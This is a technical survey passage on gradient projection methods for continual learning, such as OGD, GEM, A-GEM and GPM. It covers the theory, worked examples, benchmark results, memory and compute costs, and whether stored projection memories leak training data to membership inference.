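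Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Principal Component Analysis*, showed how. Their attacker has intercepted the principal components and holds a candidate record $z$, such as a photograph of a known person. The attacker projects $z$ onto the components and measures what is left over,

$$\lVert z - VV^\top z\rVert^2 ,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the components. If the remainder is small, the attacker concludes that $z$ was part of the data. This works because the components fit the records that produced them slightly better than they fit other records of the same kind.

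The attack became more accurate with more components and less accurate with more records. Zari and colleagues scored it by the probability that it ranks a true member above an outsider, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 1,000 images, the score reached 0.9 on both MNIST and a collection of faces. It was much lower on two tables of personal and business statistics with only 13 or 14 columns. Kwatra and Torra (2023), in *Data Reconstruction Attack Against Principal Component Analysis*, extended the theory to an attacker who tries to recover the data itself.

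Neither work attacked a GPM memory, but the conditions are similar. The attack's remainder is the squared length of $(I-P)z$, which GPM has to keep small for old inputs. A higher threshold protects old tasks better but also gives the attacker more components. GPM also uses small samples. On permuted MNIST, it stored 81 first-layer directions from 300 images after the first task. That is fewer images than in Zari and colleagues' MNIST tests, but also far fewer components than the 784 their attacker could see.

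The first layer of a convolutional network is probably less revealing. On split CIFAR-100 its inputs were patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and the seven directions from the first task describe features that almost any photograph shares. The deeper layers may be a greater concern, because an attacker with access to the network can compute a candidate image's activations and test them against the stored directions. In the last hidden layer, the 98 directions from 125 images nearly span the activations of the whole sample, so a sampled image should leave an unusually small remainder once those directions are projected out.

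ORTHOG-SUBSPACE's directions do not have this problem because they are random and independent of the data, but on photographs the method stores actual examples for replay. Adam-NSCL keeps the whole covariance matrix, which holds more detail than a short list of directions but averages over a task's full training set, making any one image harder to detect.

Zari and colleagues also tested a defence based on differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide whether any single record was included. With suitable noise in the covariance matrix, their attack did barely better than guessing. The same noise could be added to the matrix that Adam-NSCL stores, or to one that GPM computes from its sample. But relative to their size, it would most distort the smallest singular values, which Adam-NSCL uses to decide which directions are free.

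## Protecting outputs or losses instead of layer inputs

Most of the methods described so far try to hold every layer's response to old inputs fixed. This is stricter than necessary, because accuracy on an old task depends only on the network's final output, and many weight changes alter internal activations without altering that output. Another group of methods therefore treats all the weights as one vector $w$ and protects either the output for old examples or the loss on them.

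Let $f_k(z;w)$ be the network's $k$-th output for an old example $z$. In a classifier these outputs are logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. A small weight change $\Delta w$ changes the output by approximately

$$\nabla f_k(z;w)^\top \Delta w ,$$

and the loss on the example by approximately $\nabla L_z(w)^\top \Delta w$. Keeping $\Delta w$ orthogonal to the output gradient $\nabla f_k$ protects the output, and keeping it orthogonal to the loss gradient $\nabla L_z$ protects the loss.

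Layer-input protection achieves both. Within one layer, the output gradient is $\delta_k x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer input for the old example and $\delta_k$ measures how output $k$ responds to changes in $Wx$. The inner product of this gradient with the layer's weight change is $\delta_k^\top \Delta W x$, which is zero whenever $\Delta W x = 0$. The converse does not hold, because $\Delta W x$ can be nonzero and still orthogonal to $\delta_k$.

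In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, fixing every layer's response to one old image puts $100 + 100 + 10 = 210$ linear conditions on the weight change. Fixing the ten outputs takes ten conditions, and fixing the loss takes one. The output and loss conditions restrict learning on new tasks less, but they are approximate.

| Protected object | Condition on the weight change | Where it holds |
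|---|---|---|
| Layer inputs | $\Delta W x = 0$ in every layer | For steps of any size |
| Output gradients | $\nabla f_k^\top \Delta w = 0$ | Near the weights at which the gradient was computed |
| Loss gradients | $\nabla L^\top \Delta w = 0$, or $\le 0$ | For a small step from those weights |

### Orthogonal gradient descent

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which protects output gradients.

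1. Train on the first task without protection.
2. Choose some of the task's training examples. For each one, compute the gradient $u$ of a logit with respect to all the weights, at their final values.
3. Subtract from $u$ its components along the vectors $v_j$ already in memory, and store the remainder:
$$v = u - \sum_j \frac{u^\top v_j}{v_j^\top v_j}\, v_j .$$
This procedure, known as Gram–Schmidt, makes all the stored vectors perpendicular.
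4. On the next task, subtract the stored directions from each loss gradient $g$ in the same way,
$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \frac{g^\top v_j}{v_j^\top v_j}\, v_j ,$$
and take the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta\tilde g$.
5. When the task ends, return to step 2 and add its gradients to the memory.

Step 3 matters because the gradients of different examples are rarely orthogonal. Suppose a network has three weights, and two old examples have the output gradients $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Gram–Schmidt stores $(1,1,0)$ and $(0.5,-0.5,1)$. Subtracting a new gradient $(2,0,0)$'s components along these stored vectors gives $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac23,-\tfrac23)$, which is orthogonal to both old gradients. Subtracting its components along the old gradients themselves would give $(0,-1,-1)$, which is not orthogonal to either.

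As with layer-input shielding, a small enough projected step still lowers the new task's loss unless $\tilde g$ is zero. The removed part $g - \tilde g$ lies in the span of the stored vectors and is orthogonal to $\tilde g$, so $g^\top \tilde g = \lVert \tilde g\rVert^2$.

A classifier with ten classes has ten output gradients per example. Farajtabar and colleagues tried storing all ten, storing their average, and storing only the gradient for the correct class. Storing only the correct class's gradient worked slightly better than the other two and takes a tenth of the space of storing all ten, so they used it in their experiments, with 200 examples per task. Storing gradients for more examples brought diminishing returns.

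"Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning" also presents OGD as a way to avoid the privacy problems of storing old data, but OGD's memory can reveal more about the training data than GPM's. In the first layer of a fully connected network, the gradient for one example is $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the input image. The first vector OGD stores therefore contains scaled copies of a training image, one for each hidden unit with a nonzero $\delta$. Gram–Schmidt mixes later images with earlier ones but does not reliably hide them.

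### Why OGD stores output gradients

For the usual softmax and cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L = \sum_k (a_k - y_k)\,\nabla f_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.999, none of the factors $a_k - y_k$ exceeds 0.001 in size, so the loss gradient almost vanishes. The output gradients contain no such factor. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026), which takes OGD as the starting point for a method for language agents, gives the same reason for storing output gradients.

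A vanishing loss gradient does not mean that the old example is safe. Suppose the network fits an example exactly under the squared-error loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. A small weight change then raises the loss from zero to about

$$\tfrac12\left(\nabla f^\top \Delta w\right)^2 .$$

The loss gradient is zero at the starting point, so it can't be used to predict this rise. A step orthogonal to $\nabla f$ avoids the rise.

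Methods that protect losses also usually average gradients over many examples, which gives more weight to examples with longer gradients. Length would not matter for a single loss gradient, because projection depends only on direction. Suppose the network gives the correct class probability 0.999 on 99 examples in memory and 0.5 on one other. The factor for the correct class is 0.001 in size for each of the 99 and 0.5 for the other, so the one uncertain example outweighs the rest combined by about five to one, and the average gradient would protect mainly that example.

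*ONG* (2025), a later extension of OGD, describes OGD as working with "previous task gradients", which could mean gradients of the outputs or of the loss. But the algorithm the paper reproduces stores output gradients.

### When stored gradients go out of date

OGD computes the output gradients when a task ends, but later training changes the weights. It cannot recompute the gradients without the old data, so it assumes that they stay approximately correct. Farajtabar and colleagues justify this assumption by the large number of weights in modern networks. Such networks have many good solutions, so weights that suit both tasks should lie close to those that suit the first.

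A network with one weight in each of two layers shows what goes wrong when the weights move far. Its output for the input 1 is $w_1w_2$, and after the old task both weights are 1. Layer-input protection would freeze both of them, since each layer has received a nonzero input. The output gradient is $(w_2,w_1) = (1,1)$, so OGD allows movement along $(1,-1)$. At the weights $(1+t,\,1-t)$ the output is

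$$(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2 .$$

Moving to $t = 0.1$ lowers the old output by only 1%. By $t = 1$ the output has fallen to zero, even though every step was orthogonal to the stored gradient. The true gradient changed direction as the weights moved, but OGD kept using the stored one. Taking small steps does not prevent this if they add up to a large move in one direction.

A large learning rate makes the problem worse because each step can leave the region where the gradient is accurate, and because the weights may end up farther from where they started. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates degraded OGD and sometimes made it perform worse than A-GEM, a method that recomputes its gradients. They settled on 0.001 because smaller values brought no improvement. They suggest that storing higher-order derivatives could extend the region of accuracy, but this would require more memory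 and computation.

Other work has changed the geometry of the projection. OGD measures angles between weight vectors in the ordinary way, even though equal changes to two weights can have very different effects on the network's predicted probabilities. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. *ONG* combined the two methods by projecting the gradient first and then multiplying it by the inverse matrix, but *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that performance fell. The multiplication can rotate a projected step back into protected directions, as Adam can. The 2026 paper instead builds the Fisher matrix into the projection, and its experiments support this approach.

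### OGD on handwritten digits

Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, using plain SGD and five passes through each task's data. OGD stored 200 gradients per task, and A-GEM stored 200 examples per task. The table gives the accuracy on each of five permuted MNIST tasks after training on all five.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
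|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| Plain SGD | 60.6% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 92.4% |

These results from 2019 are mainly of historical interest. OGD recovered more than half of what plain training lost on the first task, but did worse there than A-GEM. OGD averaged 88.4% over the five tasks, and A-GEM averaged 89.4%. OGD did worst on the oldest task. Outdated gradients would produce this pattern, because the weights had moved farthest from where OGD computed that task's gradients.

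EWC averaged 80.6%, only one point above plain SGD. Since EWC's scores on permuted MNIST vary widely between studies, this run is weak evidence about how OGD compares with a well-tuned penalty. Joint training did worst on the newest task because each batch covered all tasks so far but the number of batches stayed the same, so the model saw fewer examples of that task.

On split MNIST with a separate output layer for each task, OGD averaged 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for joint training. A-GEM averaged 93.5%, slightly below plain SGD at 94.3%. On five tasks with digits rotated by 0 to 40 degrees, OGD and A-GEM were again close, at 88.3% and 87.3%. All the methods failed badly when the rotation between two tasks exceeded 90 degrees.

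### A guarantee for very wide networks

In theory, there is a regime in which stored gradients never go out of date. As a network gets wider, training needs to change each weight less and less. In the limit of infinite width, and for certain losses, the network behaves as a linear function of its weights throughout training:

$$f(x;w) = f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)^\top (w - w_0),$$

where $w_0$ are the initial weights. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, after the function $\nabla f(x;w_0)^\top\nabla f(x';w_0)$, which measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the output for another.

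Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD does not forget in this regime, where the whole network acts like a single linear layer whose input is the vector $\nabla f(x;w_0)$. OGD keeps every weight change orthogonal to the stored vectors, so the outputs for the corresponding examples stay exactly the same however many tasks follow.

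In the same analysis, the network learns each new task by fitting only the residual, the difference between the correct answers and what it already outputs for the new inputs. If earlier training has already solved the new task, the residual is zero and the weights do not change.

The theorem covers only examples whose gradients are in the memory. To protect a task's entire training set, OGD must store a gradient for every training example, which Bennani and colleagues call infinite memory. The network in the MNIST experiment has about 90,000 weights, and each task has 60,000 training images. The gradients from two tasks could therefore span the whole weight space, leaving no direction for learning a third. Farajtabar and colleagues avoided this by storing only 200 gradients per task, so the guarantee did not cover most of their training images.

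Bennani and colleagues prove upper bounds on the expected loss for new images from an old task. The bound for plain SGD includes a term for forgetting that the bound for OGD lacks. Both bounds grow when successive tasks are dissimilar. They are also larger when training switches back and forth between two dissimilar tasks than when it finishes one before starting the other.

To see what happens outside the linear regime, they built OGD+, which keeps old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of each task. They compared it with ordinary OGD on 15 tasks for each MNIST benchmark, 20 for split CIFAR-100, and 10 for CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird. For CUB200, they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen image network. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

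| Benchmark | Weights per training example | Forgetting, OGD | Forgetting, OGD+ | Accuracy, OGD | Accuracy, OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 2 | 9.7 points | 6.0 points | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 | 79.2% | 87.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| CUB200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Recomputing the gradients halved forgetting on rotated MNIST, so outdated gradients caused much of the forgetting there. It made no difference on the last two benchmarks, which Bennani and colleagues attribute to the larger number of weights per example. OGD still forgot a great deal on both. If the stored gradients were still accurate, the forgetting must have another cause, most plausibly that a few stored examples do not represent a whole task. Bennani and colleagues separately measured accuracy on only the stored examples, and it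 did change less as they widened the hidden layers.

### Overlap between tasks

The linear regime also makes it possible to calculate how much one task disturbs another. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. Let the rows of $\Phi_A$ be the output gradients for the examples of an old task A, with singular value decomposition $\Phi_A = U_A\Sigma_A V_A^\top$, and define the same matrices for a new task B. Under plain training, learning B changes the old outputs by

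$$U_A\,\Sigma_A\,(V_A^\top V_B)\,m ,$$

where $m$ lists how far the weights move along each main gradient direction of B. These movements depend on B's residual, so a task with nothing left to learn causes no forgetting.

The singular values of the overlap matrix $V_A^\top V_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two gradient subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. In the simplest case, A and B each have one example, with output gradients of length one. If learning B raises B's output by 1, A's output rises by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 1 at 0 degrees.

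For a single later task, the total squared change in the old outputs is at most

$$\sigma_1^2\,\cos^2\theta_1\,\lVert m\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $\Phi_A$ and $\theta_1$ is the first principal angle. Doan and colleagues extend this to several later tasks by adding up one such term for each. That step needs an extra factor, because the changes from different tasks can point the same way, and the square of a sum can then exceed the sum of the squares.

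With projection, the overlap matrix becomes $V_A^\top(I-P)V_B$, where $P$ is the projector onto the span of the stored gradients. Forgetting then comes only from the part of A's gradients outside that span. OGD stores gradients from arbitrarily chosen examples, and these gradients may largely repeat one another. Doan and colleagues therefore proposed PCA-OGD, which computes gradients for a larger sample at the end of each task and stores only their leading principal components. With $d$ stored components, the bound contains $\sigma_{d+1}$ instead of $\sigma_1$, so forgetting should be small if the singular values fall quickly.

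The gradients on rotated MNIST have this structure, with 200 components accounting for about 91% of their variance. On this benchmark, PCA-OGD with 100 stored vectors performed about as well as OGD with 200. After 15 tasks, accuracy on the first task had dropped 7 to 10 points less with PCA-OGD than with OGD. PCA-OGD had little advantage on permuted MNIST, where the variance is spread over more directions. If all the singular values were equal, no small set of components would be better than any other, and Doan and colleagues constructed a dataset on which ordinary OGD performs better.

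### Gradient episodic memory

OGD tries to keep old outputs exactly as they were, including the wrong ones. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, protects the old loss instead and allows it to fall. It stores some examples from each task and uses them to compute the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on each old task $k$ at the current weights. A step along $-g$ changes that loss by about $-\eta\, g^\top g_k$, so the step is harmless to first order if

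$$g^\top g_k \ge 0 \quad\text{for every old task } k .$$

Geometrically, the new gradient must not make an angle of more than 90 degrees with any old one. If this holds, GEM leaves $g$ alone. Otherwise it replaces $g$ by the closest vector that satisfies all the conditions, which has the form

$$\tilde g = g + \sum_k v_k\, g_k, \qquad v_k \ge 0 .$$

Finding the numbers $v_k$ means solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, with one unknown per old task. The network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used for CIFAR-100 had 1.1 million weights, but with 20 tasks the program never had more than 19 unknowns. They also added a small constant to each $v_k$, which pushes the update further towards improving old tasks.

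The test needs loss gradients because the sign of an output gradient does not show whether a change is good or bad. Raising a logit helps only if it belongs to the correct class, and otherwise hurts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato considered holding old predictions constant but rejected this because it would prevent later tasks from improving performance on earlier ones.

On twenty rotated-digit tasks with a single pass through the data, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86% and a BWT of +5 points, so accuracy on earlier tasks improved as the network learned later ones. The BWT fell to +2 points with two passes and −2 with five, while accuracy rose to 89%, matching training on shuffled data from all tasks. Unprotected training reached 43% with five passes. GEM's accuracy also depends on the size of its memory, rising on CIFAR-100 from 48.7% with 200 stored images to 65.4% with 5,120, about a tenth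 of the training data.

GEM has to compute a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, simplified it by drawing one random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks. From this batch, averaged GEM (A-GEM) computes a single reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, the update goes ahead unchanged. If not, A-GEM uses

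$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}} .$$

This is the same subtraction that OGD performs for each stored vector, but A-GEM applies it only when the two gradients conflict. Suppose a network has two weights and the old gradient is $(1,0)$. The table shows what A-GEM does to a helpful and a harmful new gradient, and the approximate changes in the losses for a learning rate of 0.1.

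| New gradient | Rule | Gradient used | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A-GEM | (2, 1) | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1) | Always project, as in OGD | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.1 |
| (−2, 1) | No protection | (−2, 1) | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| (−2, 1) | A-GEM, or always project | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.1 |

When the gradient is $(2,1)$, unconditional projection removes the component $(2,0)$, which would have helped both tasks, and the new task's loss falls a fifth as fast.

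Continuing the example shows how vanishing loss gradients affect A-GEM. Suppose the old gradient $(1,0)$ comes from one example whose output is 1 too high, under squared error, and the new task's gradient stays at $(2,1)$. Each step lowers the old output by 0.2, so it is correct after five steps. The old loss gradient is then zero, and A-GEM detects no conflict. A sixth step makes the output 0.2 too low. The old gradient reappears with the opposite sign, and A-GEM prevents the output from falling further but does not undo the overshoot. A smaller learning rate would reduce the overshoot. Because A-GEM recomputes the gradient at each step, it detects damage soon after it begins, whereas a method that stored loss gradients once and reused them would not.

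A-GEM's single condition gives a weaker guarantee than GEM's separate condition for each old task. Suppose two old tasks have the gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the new gradient is $(1,0)$. The average of the old gradients is $(1,0.5)$, which has a positive dot product with the new gradient, so A-GEM leaves the update unchanged even though the update raises the second task's loss. GEM would change it to $(0.5,0.5)$, which protects both tasks but halves the rate at which the new loss falls. Chaudhry and colleagues describe GEM as better at limiting the worst forgetting on any one task, and A-GEM as better for average accuracy.

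Doan and colleagues compared A-GEM with methods that keep their original gradients. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks.

| Benchmark | Plain SGD | A-GEM | OGD | PCA-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 76.81% | 83.40% | 80.95% | 81.44% |
| Rotated MNIST | 66.07% | 83.52% | 77.42% | 82.05% |
| Split MNIST | 95.10% | 94.25% | 96.05% | 95.96% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 56.11% | 47.55% | 69.77% | 72.70% |

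A-GEM did best on permuted and rotated MNIST, where the output gradients kept changing from task to task. On split CIFAR-100, the gradients stopped changing after the first task, and both versions of OGD did far better. This pattern fits the theory, but outdated gradients cannot explain why A-GEM did worse on CIFAR-100 than no protection. The set-up also matters a great deal, since OGD's forgetting on split CIFAR-100 was 8.3 points in this comparison and 20.9 in the one by Bennani and colleagues.

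GEM already stores old examples, so it could also train on them, which is called replay. Hess and colleagues combined GEM's projection with replay and found no clear and consistent benefit.

### Selective projection

Later methods were designed as a compromise between OGD's constant projection and A-GEM's single test. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new gradient, layer by layer, with a random sample of stored past gradients.

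The rule uses the largest cosine between the new gradient and any gradient in the sample. In the experiments, it accepts the update unchanged if this cosine exceeds a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, discards the update if the cosine is below about zero, and otherwise projects it as OGD does. Limiting the memory to 200 gradients cut storage on the MNIST benchmarks by about 90% or more.

The rule from Singh and colleagues tests an update's largest cosine with the sampled gradients, which belongs to the best-aligned gradient. They argue that an accepted update is safe because even its worst cosine is not negative, but the test does not ensure this. Suppose the memory holds $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, and the new gradient is $(1,0)$. The largest cosine is 1, so the rule accepts the update, although its cosine with the second stored gradient is −0.6 and the step raises the corresponding loss. Testing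 the smallest cosine over the whole memory would give the guarantee they describe. The rule also discards any gradient that conflicts with every stored one, even though such a gradient may still have a useful component orthogonal to all of them.

The next table averages the final accuracies that Singh and colleagues list for each task. The last two rows use a large convolutional network.

| Benchmark | Plain SGD | OGD | Selective projection |
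|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 75.7% | 68.0% | 80.5% |
| Permuted MNIST, 3 tasks | 80.3% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 13.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Split TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | 17.6% | 20.9% | 26.3% |

Selective projection roughly matched or beat OGD with far less memory on MNIST, although the paper's text ranks OGD higher on split MNIST. However, neither method beat plain SGD on permuted MNIST. Synaptic intelligence, a penalty method, reached 97.0% and 94.3% on the two MNIST benchmarks. OGD's 68.0% on split MNIST is a weak baseline because it is far below the 98.8% that Farajtabar and colleagues obtained with separate output layers.

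On TinyImageNet, selective projection ended with 24% to 29% accuracy on every task. OGD ended with only 7.5% on the first task but 45.5% on the last, compared with 26.3% for selective projection. Selective projection's higher average therefore came from the earlier tasks, and the network learned the last task much less well than it did with OGD.

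## Memory, computing time and room for further tasks

Protecting a network's outputs restricts new tasks less than protecting every layer's inputs, but it takes far more storage. An output gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, whereas a layer-input direction has one entry for every input to a single layer.

### Memory

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has 78,400 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 89,400 weights, not counting biases. OGD with 200 gradients per task therefore stores about 17.9 million numbers for each task. The three weight matrices have 784, 100 and 100 inputs, so a full set of directions for all three takes 784² + 100² + 100² = 634,656 numbers, regardless of how many tasks follow. The table assumes four bytes per number.

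| Stored item | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 89,400 | 0.36 MB |
| OGD, one task | 17.9 million | 72 MB |
| OGD, ten tasks | 179 million | 715 MB |
| GPM after ten permuted MNIST tasks | 0.44 million | 1.8 MB |
| Every layer-input direction | 0.63 million | 2.5 MB |

Saha and colleagues report that GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD on the ten permuted tasks, which agrees with these figures. GPM still stored five times as many numbers as the network has weights. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $mn$ weights, but storing its directions can take up to $n^2$ numbers, so the directions can take more memory than the weights when the layer has more inputs than outputs.

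Replay compares better with GPM when memory is counted in bytes rather than in stored numbers. Saha and colleagues let the replay methods store 1,000 digit images, which contain roughly as many numbers as GPM stores at its maximum. But a pixel fits in one byte, while an entry of a direction normally takes four, so the memory GPM uses at its maximum could hold about 3,200 digit images.

Singh and colleagues point out that OGD's storage and the computation for each projection grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a network with 7 billion weights, a single gradient in 16-bit precision takes 14 GB, and 200 of them would take 2.8 TB. A square projector for a layer of width 4,096 takes about 34 MB. If the whole network consisted of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, each projector would be as large as its weight matrix, and all the projectors together would take 14 GB,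 the same as one stored gradient. Layers that receive the same input can share a projector, which reduces the total.

Measurements on a mid-sized model are consistent with this arithmetic. In *BISECT*, Saliencro, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven recent methods on a vision transformer, an image network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. Most of these methods train low-rank adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. The stored subspace information took between 11 and 28 MB. The BISECT method keeps one 768 by 768 matrix for each of the model's 12 blocks, a total of 27 MB regardless of the number of tasks.

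Refinements of GPM can require more memory. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* adds an importance value for each stored direction, which takes only 0.1% more memory than GPM. It reports that *TRGP* (2022), an extension of GPM that also stores scaling matrices for every task, uses up to ten times as much memory as GPM. *TRGP* describes the increase as marginal and controllable, and suggests reducing it by learning the scaling matrices only for convolutional layers.

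Building a projector can also take more memory than storing it. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) attributes the heavy resource use of projection in large vision-language models, which relate images to text, partly to storing large activation matrices. A million inputs to a layer of width 4,096 take about 8 GB in 16-bit precision. Adam-NSCL avoids storing them by adding each batch to a running covariance matrix, which stays at 34 MB for a layer of this width.

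### Computing time

Shielding adds two kinds of work: computing the projector, usually once per task, and applying it at every training step.

He and Jaeger give the cost of computing a conceptor from $n$ inputs with $N$ entries each as

$$O(nN^2 + N^3),$$

which means that the work grows in proportion to this expression. The first term is the cost of building the correlation matrix and the second that of inverting it. For 55,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels, the computation took 0.42 seconds on a notebook's processor. The first term is 70 times the second in this case, but the second grows faster with width. Inverting the matrix for a layer of width 4,096 takes about 140 times as much work as for one of width 784.

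OWM's recursion avoids the inversion, and each new vector takes work proportional to $N^2$. He and Jaeger note that a conceptor could also be updated gradually with the same order of work, but they did not implement this. Zeng and colleagues give OWM's complexity for a whole network as $O(N_n N_w^2)$, where $N_n$ is the number of neurons and $N_w$ the number of inputs to each.

Applying an $N \times N$ projector to an $m \times N$ gradient takes $mN^2$ multiplications, while forming the gradient from a batch of $B$ inputs takes $BmN$. Projection therefore takes $N/B$ times as many multiplications as forming the gradient. This ratio is 78 in the first MNIST layer with a batch of ten images, but only 0.004 in a layer of width 4,096 with batches of a million pieces of text. With $k$ protected directions, an algorithm can instead multiply the gradient by the $N \times k$ matrix $M$ and then by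 its transpose, which takes fewer multiplications than using the full projector if $k$ is less than half of $N$.

Counting multiplications overstates the delay for small layers, because a graphics processor does many at once. Saha and colleagues measured total training time over all tasks, in seconds.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
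| GPM | 245 | 770 | 3,387 | 5,008 |
| Replay | 259 | 1,147 | 2,775 | 7,015 |
| OWM | 396 | 1,856 | – | – |
| A-GEM | 445 | 2,678 | 6,069 | 12,077 |
| EWC | 645 | 1,352 | 4,138 | 7,613 |
| OGD | 1,658 | – | – | – |
| Share of GPM's time spent on the SVD | 0.2% | 3% | 30% | 6% |

GPM was the fastest of these methods on three of the four benchmarks. On split CIFAR-100 and the five datasets, training on each task stopped early if the validation loss no longer improved, so some of GPM's lead there may come from fewer passes through the data rather than faster passes.

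The SVD's share of the time depends mostly on how long the network trains between SVDs. The SVD takes about 50 seconds per task on miniImageNet, which is 30% of the total, and about 60 seconds per task on the five datasets, which is 6%. The two runs used nearly the same network, but training lasted ten passes per task on miniImageNet and up to a hundred on the five datasets.

*TRGP* reports that its method took 65% longer than GPM on split CIFAR-100, 34% longer on miniImageNet and 21% longer on the five datasets. Singh and colleagues found that selective projection took at most 6 to 8% longer than plain SGD.

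In the comparison by Saliencro and colleagues, setting up for a new task took 10 to 127 seconds on one graphics card. Their own method, BISECT, was the fastest. It uses a randomized SVD, which multiplies the matrix by a few random vectors and searches for the leading directions only among the results. This made the set-up five times as fast as with a full SVD.

### How the free subspace fills

A layer with $n$ inputs has $n$ perpendicular directions and no more. If task $i$ adds $k_i$ new ones to the protected subspace, then after $t$ tasks

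$$n - (k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_t)$$

directions remain free. No $k_i$ is negative, so each new task can only shrink the free subspace or leave it as it is, unless the method deliberately releases old directions. Zeng and colleagues accordingly measure the remaining capacity of a layer by the rank of its projector, the number of independent directions that it lets through.

Rank doesn't measure how much of the space a soft shield uses, because the shield lets some of the update through in every direction. He and Jaeger instead use the quota, the mean of the conceptor's singular values. In a plane, a conceptor that keeps 90% of one direction and 40% of the other has a quota of 65%, so it uses about two thirds of the plane.

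On permuted MNIST, the second task raised the quota of CAB's input layer by 0.1, and the tenth raised it by 0.03. The input has 784 pixels, so these increases correspond to about 78 and 24 directions. GPM protects each direction either fully or not at all, but its counts for the same layer are similar. The table shows how many directions each task added in one of Saha and colleagues' GPM runs.

| Inputs to | Task 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total | Available |
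|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 81 | 71 | 70 | 61 | 57 | 50 | 46 | 41 | 35 | 31 | 543 | 784 |
| Second layer | 60 | 22 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Output layer | 41 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 88 | 100 |

Each permuted task occupies an equally large part of the input space, but later tasks add fewer protected directions because more of each new image falls by chance within the directions already protected. After nine tasks, GPM protected 512 of the 784 input directions, or 65%. An image with randomly shuffled pixels would then already have roughly 65% of its squared length inside the protected subspace, so GPM only had to add enough directions to reach its threshold of 95%.

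After six tasks, the second layer had no free directions left, so the projection removed its entire gradient and the network learned the last four tasks with that layer frozen. It still averaged about 94% accuracy over the ten tasks, because the first layer and the output layer had room left.

Similar tasks fill the space more slowly because their inputs share directions, which GPM stores only once. The sequence of five dissimilar datasets filled 78% of GPM's memory, and twenty miniImageNet tasks, all photographs, filled 76%. Saha and colleagues used stricter thresholds for the miniImageNet tasks, which would add directions. They conclude that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of tasks as unrelated as the five datasets.

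These percentages cover the whole network and mostly reflect its widest layers. On split CIFAR-100, the layers filled at very different rates. The second convolutional layer gained 125 directions from the first task and only 16 from the sixth. The number rose again to 56 for the ninth, probably because Saha and colleagues raised the threshold with every task. The last hidden layer gained about 100 directions from every task and had used 1,012 of its 2,048 by the end. At that rate, it would be full after nine or ten more tasks, even though all the images are photographs of the same kind.

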